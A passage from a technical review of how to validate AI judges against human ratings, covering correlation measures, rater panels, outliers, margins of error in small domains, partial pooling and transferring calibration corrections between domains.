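*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) combines the four levels with three coefficients to make 12 measures. The coefficients are Pearson's; Spearman's, which uses ranks; and Kendall's, which counts how many pairs of items both scorers put in the same order. The paper applies the measures to 32 automatic scorers, 18 of them GPT models with different settings, on 30 sets of human ratings. On SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries, no two measures ranked the scorers identically, and the rankings differed more between measures that used different levels.

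The team then tested how well each measure distinguishes between scorers, using the average p-value over all pairs, and how consistently it ranks them on two random halves of the prompts. These are the results for Pearson's coefficient.

| Level | Average p-value (lower is better) | Consistency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs at once | 0.107 | 0.774 |
| Within each prompt | 0.128 | 0.768 |
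| System averages | 0.136 | 0.698 |
| Within each system | 0.168 | 0.653 |

Of the 12 measures, Pearson's correlation over all outputs did best on both tests. But these tests can't show whether a measure rewards the right ability, because a measure can reward the wrong one very consistently.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) gives a clear example using data from WMT, an annual machine-translation conference that tests automatic scorers against expert ratings. The 2024 English–German test included a control scorer that uses only the source sentence. It gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it can't rank them. Yet its correlation over all outputs was 0.262, which put it 13th of 26 scorers, above BERTScore (0.201) and BLEU (0.149), which do use the translations. The control had presumably learned which sentences are hard to translate.

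Dilanni and Deutsch propose a correlation of pairwise differences. For each pair of translations of the same sentence, they subtract one human score from the other, in both orders, and do the same with the scorer's scores. They then calculate a single Pearson correlation over the differences from all sentences, which is zero for the source-only control.

If every system translates every sentence, the result is the same as subtracting each sentence's average from its scores and correlating the remainders. This is the within-domain correlation from the earlier formula, with each sentence as its own domain. In the invented table it is 0.68, and making prompt 3 easier does not change it.

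Averaging a separate correlation for each sentence would also remove the effect of sentence difficulty, but it gives too much weight to trivial differences. If all the systems but one translate a sentence perfectly and the last makes a tiny error, that error alone determines the sentence's correlation. Pairwise differences keep the original scale, so such an error counts for little. Measures based only on which translation is better also treat a tiny preference like a large one.

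Nobody knows the true ranking of the scorers, so Dilanni and Deutsch looked at cases where the right result seemed obvious. One control scorer is given the translation but not the source, so it can detect clumsy wording but not a wrong meaning. It came 16th by pairwise differences, the new measure, and between sixth and 11th by the three other measures. On 2023 English–German data, two further rounds of human ratings came first and second by pairwise differences, but fifth and eighth by a measure based on the order of each pair. This is good evidence for pairwise differences, though part of it rests on Dilanni and Deutsch's view that errors of meaning should count for more than errors of style. A single extreme score can also badly distort the measure.

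### Strong and weak systems

Pairwise differences remove the effect of easy and hard prompts but keep the differences between systems. In the invented table, a judge that recognised which system wrote an answer and gave it the average human score for that system would reach 0.89. The actual judge, which varies its scores by answer, reaches 0.68.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi average the share of human labels saved over all pairs of systems. For each pair, this share is the squared correlation of score differences described earlier. Computing the correlation separately for each pair also removes the effect of the average gap between the two systems. The judge in the table ranks the systems perfectly, but it gets zero for every pair and so would save no labels.

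Squaring discards the sign, so a judge whose differences always went in the opposite direction to the human ones would get the maximum score. That makes sense when the goal is to save labels, because the method can reverse the judge's scores, but the figure doesn't measure agreement.

Correlation between system averages depends even more on how much the systems differ. Suppose the judge's average for each system equals the human average plus an independent error. If the human averages have a standard deviation of s and the errors a standard deviation of e, the correlation will be about

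s / √(s² + e²)

If the judge's errors are 0.5 points in both cases, the correlation is 0.95 when s is 1.5 and 0.45 when s is 0.25.

One or two very weak systems can account for most of the spread in scores. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) recalculated the correlations from WMT's 2019 test after removing systems whose human scores were far from the median.

| Translation | Scorer | All systems | Without outliers |
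|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| English–German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Gujarati–English | YiSi-2 | −0.57 | 0.82 |

For English–German, two outliers among 22 systems made YiSi-2 seem to agree closely with human raters, although its scores had no relation to theirs for the other 20. The outliers also hid most of the difference between ESIM and BLEU. In the Gujarati case, the outlier lowered the correlation because most metrics wrongly rated that system above a better one. Dropping it would hide a real failure, so it is best to report the correlation both with and without outliers.

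Limiting the comparison to the best few systems makes the correlation unstable. For German–English, BLEU's correlation with human scores was about −1 for the top four systems and about +1 for those ranked second to fifth. Mathur and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to tell from such small groups whether scorers become less reliable as systems improve.

A recent AI judge shows how the spread among systems affects correlation. In *FindLink*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) present a system that assesses links between findings in cancer research. An AI judge and three human reviewers gave answers to 24 questions scores out of 5. The correlation between the judge's and the reviewers' average scores for 12 systems was 0.958 (95% interval 0.854 to 0.989). According to the paper, the judge captures meaningful differences between systems and does more than separate a small cluster of similar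 ones.

Three systems averaged about 1 or less from both the judge and the reviewers. The reviewers gave invalid answers zero, so some of these systems may have failed to produce usable answers, which a judge can easily detect. Without these three systems, the correlation between the judge's and the reviewers' published averages is 0.83. Among the five systems in the middle of the human ranking, it is only 0.32.

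The last figure is weak evidence against the judge. Choosing systems with similar scores automatically lowers the correlation, and with five systems the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.9. The judge also ranked the top four systems in the same order as the reviewers. But the high overall correlation is little evidence of how well the judge distinguishes average systems.

The correlation is also weak evidence of agreement on any one system. The reviewers gave Hunyuan-7B an average of 3.48 and ranked it fifth, while the judge gave it 2.25 and put it joint eighth. The judge gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the same 2.25, but the reviewers gave it only 2.30. Wei and colleagues cite the Hunyuan gap as a warning that correlation doesn't make the judge interchangeable with people on single items. The scoring rules may have contributed to the gap. The judge gave one overall score, normally capped at 2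 if an answer had a serious error in a central claim. The reviewers scored up to five criteria separately, and the team averaged them, so the same error might have lowered the score less.

### What the systems differ in

Even the ranking of judges can depend on which systems are pooled. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, study expert ratings of translations, where each rating is the sum of penalties for wrong meaning (adequacy) and for clumsy or ungrammatical language (fluency). Suppose the two penalties are independent across systems, and the adequacy penalty has nine times the variance of the fluency penalty. A judge that measures only adequacy, and does so perfectly, then has a correlation of √0.9 ≈ 0.95 with the total, while a judge that perfectly measures only fluency has a correlation of √0.1 ≈ 0.32. In a pool where the fluency penalty has nine times the variance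 of the adequacy penalty, these correlations are reversed.

This balance differs a lot between WMT datasets, which contain only the systems that happened to be included that year. Shayegh and Kazemi measure the balance as

β = variance of adequacy / (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency)

They let the analyst choose a value of β, then weight the systems to produce it, keeping the weights as equal as possible. They don't call this removing bias, because the right value depends on the true distribution of systems, which nobody knows. The data also limit which values are possible. For example, weighting can't make fluency dominate if no two systems differ mainly in fluency.

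The same thing probably happens to AI judges. A judge that rewards clear formatting will look accurate on systems that differ mainly in formatting, and much less accurate on systems that all format well but differ in how often they get facts right.

### Two panels rate the same summaries

In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) varied the human raters while keeping the systems fixed. The study used SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 summaries written by 16 systems for the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and the dataset keeps their ratings separate. The judges were six versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Narayanan calculated each judge's rating as the average of the scores 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave each score.

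The table gives the correlations over all summaries for the largest judge.

| Criterion | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A developer would consider this judge moderately good when comparing it with the expert ratings but worthless when comparing it with the crowd ratings. A better judge wouldn't help with the crowd ratings. From the smallest model to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.053. The experts predicted the crowd ratings no better than the judge did.

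Researchers often check human labels by measuring whether the raters agree, and both panels pass this check. The reliability of the average rating, which is 1 if it contains no noise, was between 0.71 and 0.96 for the experts and about 0.83 for the crowd. Correcting the correlations for noise makes little difference. For coherence, the judge's correlation would rise to 0.64 with the experts and stay at 0.03 with the crowd.

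The panels do differ on another check. Narayanan calculated how much of the variance in each set of scores depends on the system that wrote the summary and how much depends on the article it summarises.

| Scores | Variance between systems | Variance between articles |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 18–34% | 5–23% |
| Crowd | about 1% | 11–16% |
| Largest judge | 32–45% | 13–18% |
| Expected by chance | 0.9% | 6.2% |

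The crowd ratings contain no detectable information about which system is better, so they can't be used to validate a judge whose purpose is to rank systems. A team could check whether ratings distinguish between systems without a second panel, using any set of ratings that covers several systems. Passing this check isn't sufficient, because a panel that rewarded length would also distinguish between systems. The judge's scores follow length to some extent, but length explains little of the difference in scores between systems. Removing its effect lowers the share of variance explained by system only from 39.5% to 36.9%.

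Narayanan ruled out several explanations for the gap. The crowd ratings barely depend on length. The crowdworkers also did not just give one overall impression under four headings, because their overall scores correlated at only 0.07 with the experts'.

The cause remains unknown. The panels differed in procedure as well as expertise, since the experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores in the second. SummEval reports that agreement among the experts rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. Agreement among the crowdworkers was 0.49, higher than the experts' initial figure. The study also covers only one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt template. Narayanan warns against concluding that crowdworkers are careless. The crowdworkers were screened native English speakers who earned an average of $12 an hour, and the study doesn't show that either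 panel is right.

Articles account for 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowd ratings and systems for about 1%, yet the ratings are about 83% reliable. The crowdworkers must therefore agree mainly about individual summaries, and their shared judgments have almost nothing to do with the experts' views. This is strange, and an error in the data could explain it. If the crowd ratings had been matched to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the crowdworkers would still agree with each other and the articles would still differ, but any link with the systems, the experts or the judge would almost disappear.

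Narayanan checked the data by counting the ratings and reproducing published figures for agreement within the panels, but such an error would not change the count or those figures. SummEval also found almost no correlation between the panels, so any such error is probably as old as the dataset. Checking whether the crowd gave low ratings to obviously broken summaries would help show whether the error exists.

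The choice of panel also matters in machine translation. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) collected detailed expert ratings of translations that crowdworkers had already scored for WMT. The new ratings changed which automatic scorers ranked best. Most of the scorers also correlated more strongly with the expert rankings than the crowd scores did.

### Items that raters agree or disagree about

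Raters within one panel disagree too, and a pooled label such as the median hides this. In the software engineering study described earlier, He and colleagues sorted items by how closely the human scores matched. The table gives their results for GPT-4 judging how well commit messages explain the reason for a change, and for GPT-4-turbo judging how well summaries of Java code cover its content. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The last column compares each person with the median of the other raters.

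| Items | Share | Between people | Judge and median | Person and median of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Commit messages** | 100% | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| All six raters agree | 21% | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Scores span one point | 29% | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Scores span two points or more | 50% | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| **Java summaries** | 100% | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| All three raters agree | 51% | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
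| Two raters agree | 45% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| All three differ | 4% | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

People seem to be far better than the judge on clear items and worse on contested ones partly because the items are sorted by how much the human raters agree, as explained earlier. If three raters each tossed a coin to accept or reject every item, all three would agree on about a quarter of the items and only one pair in three would agree on each of the rest, even though no item was clearer than any other.

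In one of the study's checks, five raters sort the commit messages and the sixth is compared with their median. The sixth rater's agreement on the unanimous messages is then 0.76 instead of 1.00. GPT-4 still does significantly worse than people on these messages, so its weakness on clear messages is real, but the table exaggerates it.

The judge's lead on contested items is even less reliable. For code summaries, He and colleagues treated each of the three human raters in turn as the judge and counted a summary as contested if the other two disagreed. The human judge led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. For commit messages, they used three raters to sort the messages and the other three to measure agreement, and GPT-4's lead shrank to 0.03. Neither result shows that an AI judge rates contested items better than a person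 would.

Sorting the items also changes the spread of their scores. Claude Opus 4.8 had an alpha of 0.60 over all commit messages but −0.03 over the unanimous ones. He et al. attribute such low values to lopsided scores, which can lower alpha even when a judge's errors are small.

None of the three newer models in the study (Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) consistently agreed with people more than the older judges did. But the comparison favours the older judges, because the original studies had picked them as the best of several on these same ratings, and the newer models used prompts chosen for the older ones.

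He and colleagues propose a single score that gives more weight to items on which people agree. Random scoring gets 0 and the human raters get 1. Contested commit messages make up half the items but receive 17% of the weight. This avoids fixed groups, but the same ratings set the weights and define the human standard, so the earlier problem returns. In the coin-tossing example, only the unanimous items would get any weight. The three raters would score 1 and a fourth person tossing a coin would score 0, although all four are equally good. Real raters have far more in common than coin tossers, so the effect is smaller, but a judge can still score below 1 without being worse than a person.

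### What to report with a correlation

A correlation means little unless the report states the level at which it was calculated, the coefficient used, the systems included, how much their scores vary and whether a few outliers produce the result. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* lists correlations between AI judges and experts from 13 studies, ten using Pearson's coefficient and three using Spearman's. They range from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Without the details above, readers can't tell whether the judge with 0.94 is better than the one with 0.40 or only graded a more varied set of answers.

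*Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) compares the accuracies that GPT-4o and human graders assign to models on Japanese school tests. The correlation across models was 0.90 in science and 0.60 in mathematics. For the Japanese-language test, the paper advises caution about the judge, but notes that there were only four open-ended questions and that human graders gave all the models accuracies near 25%. With so little variation, even a good judge could have a low correlation.

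The report should also cover the number of raters, their expertise, their instructions, whether they saw each other's scores, and how the team combined their ratings. If the judge is meant to rank systems, the report should include the share of variance in the human ratings that lies between systems.

Correlation doesn't show whether a judge scores consistently higher or lower than people by a fixed amount, so the report should also give the size of the judge's errors or its exact agreement with people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges on 1,994 items with three human ratings each. Thirty-six judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human scores, but only 27 of those also passed a test comparing their kappa with the kappa between people.

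A more informative summary of the results for FindLink's judge would give the correlation between system averages both for all 12 systems (0.96) and without the three weakest (0.83). It would also include that the averages differed by 0.35 points on a typical system and 1.23 on the worst, and that three reviewers scored 24 questions criterion by criterion. All of this is in the paper or follows from its tables.

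Outsiders can rarely make the equivalent check for raters. Narayanan examined 13 datasets that researchers use to validate judges and found that only SummEval allows a comparison of two panels on individual items. WMT's data allow it only for system averages. Most of the others lack a second identifiable panel, and some merge their raters' scores or release only the ratings that agree most. Publishing every rating, labeled with an anonymous rater code and the panel, would let readers see how much the result depends on the choice of raters.

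## Whether small domains can be measured, and corrections carried between them

Separate figures and group-by-group corrections both need human labels from every domain. A team that splits 1,000 labels evenly among 20 domains has only 50 for each. For raw agreement, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the agreement rate and n is the number of labelled items. The table assumes 80% agreement.

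| Labels in each domain | Margin for one domain | Margin for the difference between two domains |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | ±3.5 points |
| 250 | ±5.0 | ±7.0 |
| 100 | ±7.8 | ±11.1 |
| 50 | ±11.1 | ±15.7 |
| 25 | ±15.7 | ±22.2 |

If a judge's true agreement is 85% in one domain and 75% in another, a team needs about 250 labels in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With 50 in each, the chance is about 24%, and only an observed gap of roughly 16 points or more would be significant. A team that reports only its significant gaps will therefore overstate their size.

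Real validation studies are often this small. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) checked its judge on 60 items in each of two domains. Agreement with people ranged from 62% to 78% on engineering questions and from 62% to 80% on cooking questions. The paper concludes that the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, but each of those percentages has a margin of error of 10 to 12 points. *ProactBench* (2026) had about four items for each combination of model and situation, and acknowledges that this is too few to estimate kappa for each model.

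The usual formula is also unreliable in small samples. If a judge agrees with people on all 15 items in a domain, the formula gives 100% with a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, an alternative designed for proportions, gives 80% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that standard intervals contain the true value less often than they should when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for a single rate and, for samples below 100, warns against bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data. Arawjo's software reports no results when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

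More AI verdicts can't make an agreement rate more precise, because only items with human labels show whether the judge agrees with people. But they can help measure how good a system is in a small domain, through prediction-powered inference. Arawjo estimates that 50 human labels would count as about 75 if the squared correlation between judge and human scores is 0.4, which would lower the margin of error from 11 points to 9.

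Some decisions need less precision. *AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a pass-or-fail test of AI judges against human annotators. Across 20 datasets, models that passed with 300 items usually also passed with about 100, though the result took more items to stabilize where people disagreed more.

### Testing the difference

Suppose a judge agrees with people in 34 of 50 coding comparisons and 30 of 50 writing comparisons. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of 19 points, so these data provide almost no evidence that the judge is better at coding. A team that looked at each domain separately might still conclude that the judge works on coding but not on writing, because only the coding interval (55% to 81%, against 46% to 74% for writing) excludes the 50% that a coin toss would achieve.

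Comparing the intervals by eye can also lead the team to miss a significant difference. With 100 items in each domain, agreement rates of 80% and 67% have overlapping intervals, but the 13-point difference is significant because it exceeds its 12-point margin of error. The team should calculate an interval for the difference itself.

When two judges grade the same items, the test should use the pairing. If one judge agrees with people on 44 of 50 items and the other on 40, the margin of error for the 8-point difference is about 14 points when the analyst treats the samples as separate. A paired analysis reduces it to about 9 points if the judges differ on only six items in whether they agree with people. To show that the judges' relative performance changes between domains, a team has to compare the gap in one domain with the gap in the other. With 50 items and equally good pairing in each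 domain, the margin for that comparison is about 13 points.

The reversal in rank between the two small judges in Tiwari's study illustrates the problem. A standard test that treats the two correlations as independent gives a p-value of about 0.07 for LLaMA's lead on instruction following, before correcting for the five categories in which a reversal could have appeared.

### Fixing the slices in advance

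If a team runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each must reach the 0.25% level, and the margin of error for the difference between two domains with 50 labels each grows from 16 points to 24. Comparing every pair of 20 domains takes 190 tests, which makes the threshold stricter still. Arawjo recommends step-down methods, which apply the strictest threshold to the smallest p-value and then relax it for larger ones. These methods miss fewer real differences than Bonferroni, but they can't make up for a lack of labels.

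Choosing a few slices in advance helps more. Before anyone sees the judge's scores, the team should write down how it will assign prompts to domains, which differences it will test and what it will do with domains that have too few labels. It can still look for unexpected problems if it first sets aside half of the labels. It explores the other half, then tests each slice that looks bad once on the labels it set aside.

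The team can also decide in advance how to divide its labels between domains. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, suggests collecting more human ratings for the kinds of item on which the judge predicts those ratings poorly. If the judge's errors have twice the standard deviation on writing as on coding, and the domains are equally large, labelling twice as many writing answers as coding answers gives the most precise pooled estimate. Estimating both domains equally precisely requires four times as many. The team therefore has to know whether it will rely on the pooled estimate or the separate ones before it collects the labels.

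### Near-tied models and random subsets

A changed ranking within a slice means little until the analyst knows how often a random slice of the same size would produce one. Zheng and Yang (2026) made this comparison in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* for pairs of models from different families whose scores on a benchmark were within one percentage point of each other. DIF, or differential item functioning, means that an item favours one group over another of equal ability, and the groups here were model families such as Qwen and Llama.

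The team kept the half of each benchmark with the smallest family effects and weighted those items to preserve the original mix of subjects and difficulty. It then did the same with 1,000 random halves. It chose the items using models from one set of owners and ranked models from a different set, to avoid choosing and testing on the same results.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Order reversed, selected items | Order reversed, typical random half |
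|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On WinoGrande, a third of the near-tied pairs changed order, but about as many did so with random items, so the reversals should not be attributed to the removal of items that favour particular families. On the other four benchmarks, the selected items produced more reversals than any of the 1,000 random halves. The size of this effect is less certain, because a different method of adjusting for ability reduced the excess over random items from 17–29 points to 8–23.

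The overall rankings barely changed. Between 2.5% and 4.2% of all pairs from different families reversed, and no family benefited consistently across the benchmarks. Zheng and Yang ranked models on questions with known answers, so the results don't directly measure how stable rankings of AI judges are. But the control is easy to copy. A team that finds a different best judge on its 50 coding items can draw 1,000 random sets of 50 from the whole test and count how often the best judge changes.

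### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between a separate figure for each domain and one figure for all of them. A hierarchical model treats the true domain rates as scattered around an overall mean m with variance τ². Each observed rate also contains sampling error, with variance σ². *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) derives the resulting estimate:

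estimate = m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (observed rate − m)

Suppose eight domains have 50 labels each, their average agreement is 80%, and the variance of their observed rates is 57 squared percentage points. Sampling error alone would produce a variance of about 32. The remaining 25 is the estimate of τ², the variance of the true rates, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the observed agreement on coding is 68%, coding's own data get a weight of 25 / 57 = 0.44, and its estimated true rate is 80 − 0.44 × 12 = 74.7%.

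With the same τ², the adjustment would be larger for a domain with fewer labels and smaller for one with more.

| Labels | Observed rate | Weight on the domain's own data | Estimate | Margin without pooling | Margin with partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68% | 0.28 | 76.6% | ±15.7 | ±8.3 |
| 50 | 68% | 0.44 | 74.7% | ±11.1 | ±7.3 |
| 500 | 68% | 0.89 | 69.4% | ±3.5 | ±3.3 |

These margins assume that m and τ² are known exactly, so margins that allowed for error in both would be somewhat wider. Eight domains give only a rough estimate of τ². Even if all eight had the same true rate, chance would produce a variance of 57 or more about 9% of the time. If the observed variance had been 32 or less, the estimate of τ² would have been zero, and every domain's estimate would have been the pooled 80%.

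*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) proves that partial pooling lowers the squared error, averaged over domains, if the domains fit the assumed distribution. In the example with 50 labels, this average falls from 32 to 14. But the error can rise in an unusual domain. If the true agreement on coding were 65%, the estimate would be about 8 points too high on average, and the 95% interval would contain the true rate only about a third of the time. Partial pooling can thus hide the unusual domains that separate figures are meant to reveal. *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion* (2025) notes that such intervals contain the true rate 95% of the time on average across domains, but not necessarily in each one. It describes another kind of interval that has 95% coverage in every domain and is still narrower on average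 than intervals from separate analyses.

Pulling each domain's estimate towards a prediction for that domain can work better than pulling all the estimates towards the same mean. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested this on 68,371 responses that users had rated from 1 to 100. They divided the responses into 63 domains, one for each pairing of 21 models with three conversation types, and repeatedly sampled a tenth of the ratings, about 108 per domain. GPT-5-nano, acting as the judge, predicted the users' ratings. Because the researchers had all the ratings, they could calculate the true average for each domain.

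| Method | Typical error, in rating points |
|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 2.51 |
| Correction with judge scores, each domain separately | 2.42 |
| The same, with partial pooling towards the judge's prediction for the domain | 2.25 |
| The same, also sharing information among domains with the same model | 1.94 |
| Partial pooling with judge scores and features such as response length | 1.53 |

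The judge's correlation with the users was only 0.40 for single responses but 0.93 for domain averages, so it was much better at identifying highly rated domains than highly rated responses. In one sample, the best method narrowed the intervals from 15 points to 7 in the quarter of domains with the least precise estimates. In a second study, of one model's accuracy on 34 types of task, pulling the estimates towards a common mean barely improved on the separate estimates. Most of the benefit came from the extra information.

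The method also depends on random sampling. Kawano and colleagues oversampled responses that users had rejected, making them about twice as likely to enter the sample. This biased ordinary estimates, and collecting more ratings didn't remove the bias. A company that sends only complaints to its human raters has this problem in every domain.

### Pooling graders and clustering prompts

The UK AI Security Institute's framework for estimating several grader biases in one analysis, which Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present in *Skewed Score*, applies partial pooling to graders rather than domains. It assumes an unobserved continuous score behind each grade from 1 to 10:

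underlying score = overall average + grader effect + effect of the model that wrote the answer

The framework models the effects of human graders with one distribution and those of AI graders with another. It can therefore estimate how much stricter AI graders are in general, and it pulls the estimate for a grader with few scored answers towards the average for that type of grader.

A team could extend the framework to domains by adding an effect for each combination of grader and domain and drawing these effects from a common distribution. The team could then estimate a judge's bias in each domain while limiting the influence of small samples. Dubois and colleagues illustrate the method only with simulated data, so their examples don't show how well it works on real graders.

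Even the number of labels in a domain can be misleading if many prompts are nearly the same. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), a paper for an ICML 2026 workshop, presents a model that groups prompts by the similarity of their embeddings and estimates the number of groups from the data. In the model, all prompts in a group share one success rate, and the overall rate is the unweighted average of the group rates.

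The team tested the model on four sets of prompts designed to make language models misbehave, and found that the usual methods overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If the same applied to a domain with 50 labels at 80% agreement, the true margin of error would be 13 to 26 points instead of 11.

This hierarchical model pools completely within each group and does not pull the groups towards one another, so it does little partial pooling despite its name. It also changes what the overall figure measures, because a group of 20 similar prompts counts the same as a single unusual one. For one language model and set of attacks, the estimated success rate fell from 31% to about 26%, and the interval narrowed from 22–40% to 24–28%. The narrower interval describes the groups already in the test, so it doesn't include the uncertainty about which other kinds of prompt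 users might send. Llewellyn and colleagues did not test the hierarchical model on AI judges.

### Borrowing a correction from another domain

A team with no labels in a domain might try a correction fitted in another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested how well this works. Thirteen judges stated the probability that an answer was correct, in eight domains that included mathematics, code and summaries. The researchers fitted corrections on 24 items from one domain and tested them on 24 items from another. They also fitted corrections on the 16 remaining items from the second domain. They tested 1,176 transfers, each a combination of a judge, an ordered pair of domains and one of the two models that wrote the answers.

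The main results come from 448 of these transfers, with eight small judges and one answer model. The measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not). A correction does harm if it raises this score, which averaged 0.414 before correction.

| Correction | Where it was fitted | Transfers harmed | Average Brier score |
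|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | One other domain | 34% | 0.362 |
| Temperature scaling | One other domain | 13% | 0.267 |
| Temperature scaling | All seven other domains | 17% | 0.251 |
| Platt scaling | 16 items from the target domain | 12% | 0.278 |
| Temperature scaling | 16 items from the target domain | 9% | 0.243 |

The largest difference in harm rate, 34% versus 9%, reflects both the labels and the method. Labels from the target domain reduced the rate from 34% to 12% with Platt scaling, but only from 13% to 9% with temperature scaling, where the 95% intervals overlap almost entirely (2% to 26% and 0% to 24%).

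Temperature scaling may transfer well here because the judges were badly overconfident. A judge that always gave a probability of 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25, much better than these judges' scores before correction and about as good as the best scores after it. Much of the improvement could therefore come from pulling extreme probabilities towards 50%, which would help an overconfident judge in almost any domain. Platt scaling also adjusts for how often answers in the first domain are correct, and that rate can be different in the second.

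The difference in answer accuracy between two domains was a poor predictor of failed transfer. In the main test, the correlation between this gap and the change in Brier score after Platt scaling was only 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. With answers from the second model, it fell to 0.09. Afrin and Shihab illustrate how the gap can mislead with a judge that assigns a 25% chance of being correct to half of the answers and 75% to the rest. These probabilities are exactly right in one domain, but in another, 75% of the first half and 25% of the second are correct. Half of all answers are correct in both domains, so the gap is zero, but every probability in the second domain is wrong by 50 points. The judge's own Brier score on the 16 target items was a better warning sign with both answer models.

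Corrections borrowed from another domain may be riskier for better judges. Among four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another domain did harm in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only large judge in the study, it raised the average Brier score from 0.232 to 0.284, whereas Platt scaling fitted on 16 items from the target domain lowered it to 0.180 and never did harm. One judge is too few to establish a trend, but a less overconfident judge has less to gain from a rough correction.

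The study used no human ratings. Most labels came from rules, such as checking whether the final number was right or the code passed its tests, and a small language model decided borderline cases in two domains. Each domain had only 40 items, so some of the apparent harm must be noise. The 448 transfers also reuse the same eight judges and eight domains, so they provide much less evidence than 448 independent tests would.

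*Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) supports the general pattern with human ratings. It tested corrections moved between seven sets of ratings on five-point scales. On average, these were better than no correction but much worse than corrections fitted on the same set. For the paper's own method, which adjusts a judge's internal representations, the average error score was 0.850 after a transfer and 0.473 without one. A correction for the fluency of summaries worked almost as well for their consistency with the article as one fitted on consistency ratings (0.201 against 0.199), while corrections from two collections of chatbot responses increased the error on several of the summary ratings. In all three tests of a simpler correction, 100 training items from the same set were again nearly enough, giving an error score within 0.011 of the score with all the training data,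 although the researchers used further labels for validation.

Transferring a correction can also make judges consistent without making them accurate. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026), a correction fitted on one collection of conversations brought different judges' score distributions three to ten times closer together on another. But on the second collection, most judges were no better at picking the more successful conversation than a rule that always chose the shorter one. That rule was right 65% of the time, while people agreed with one another 84% of the time.

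A team could in principle apply partial pooling to corrections too. With 16 labels in a domain, it could fit a temperature there and pull that value towards the average for other domains, giving the local fit more weight as labels accumulate. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) lists joint calibration across different tasks as an open problem.
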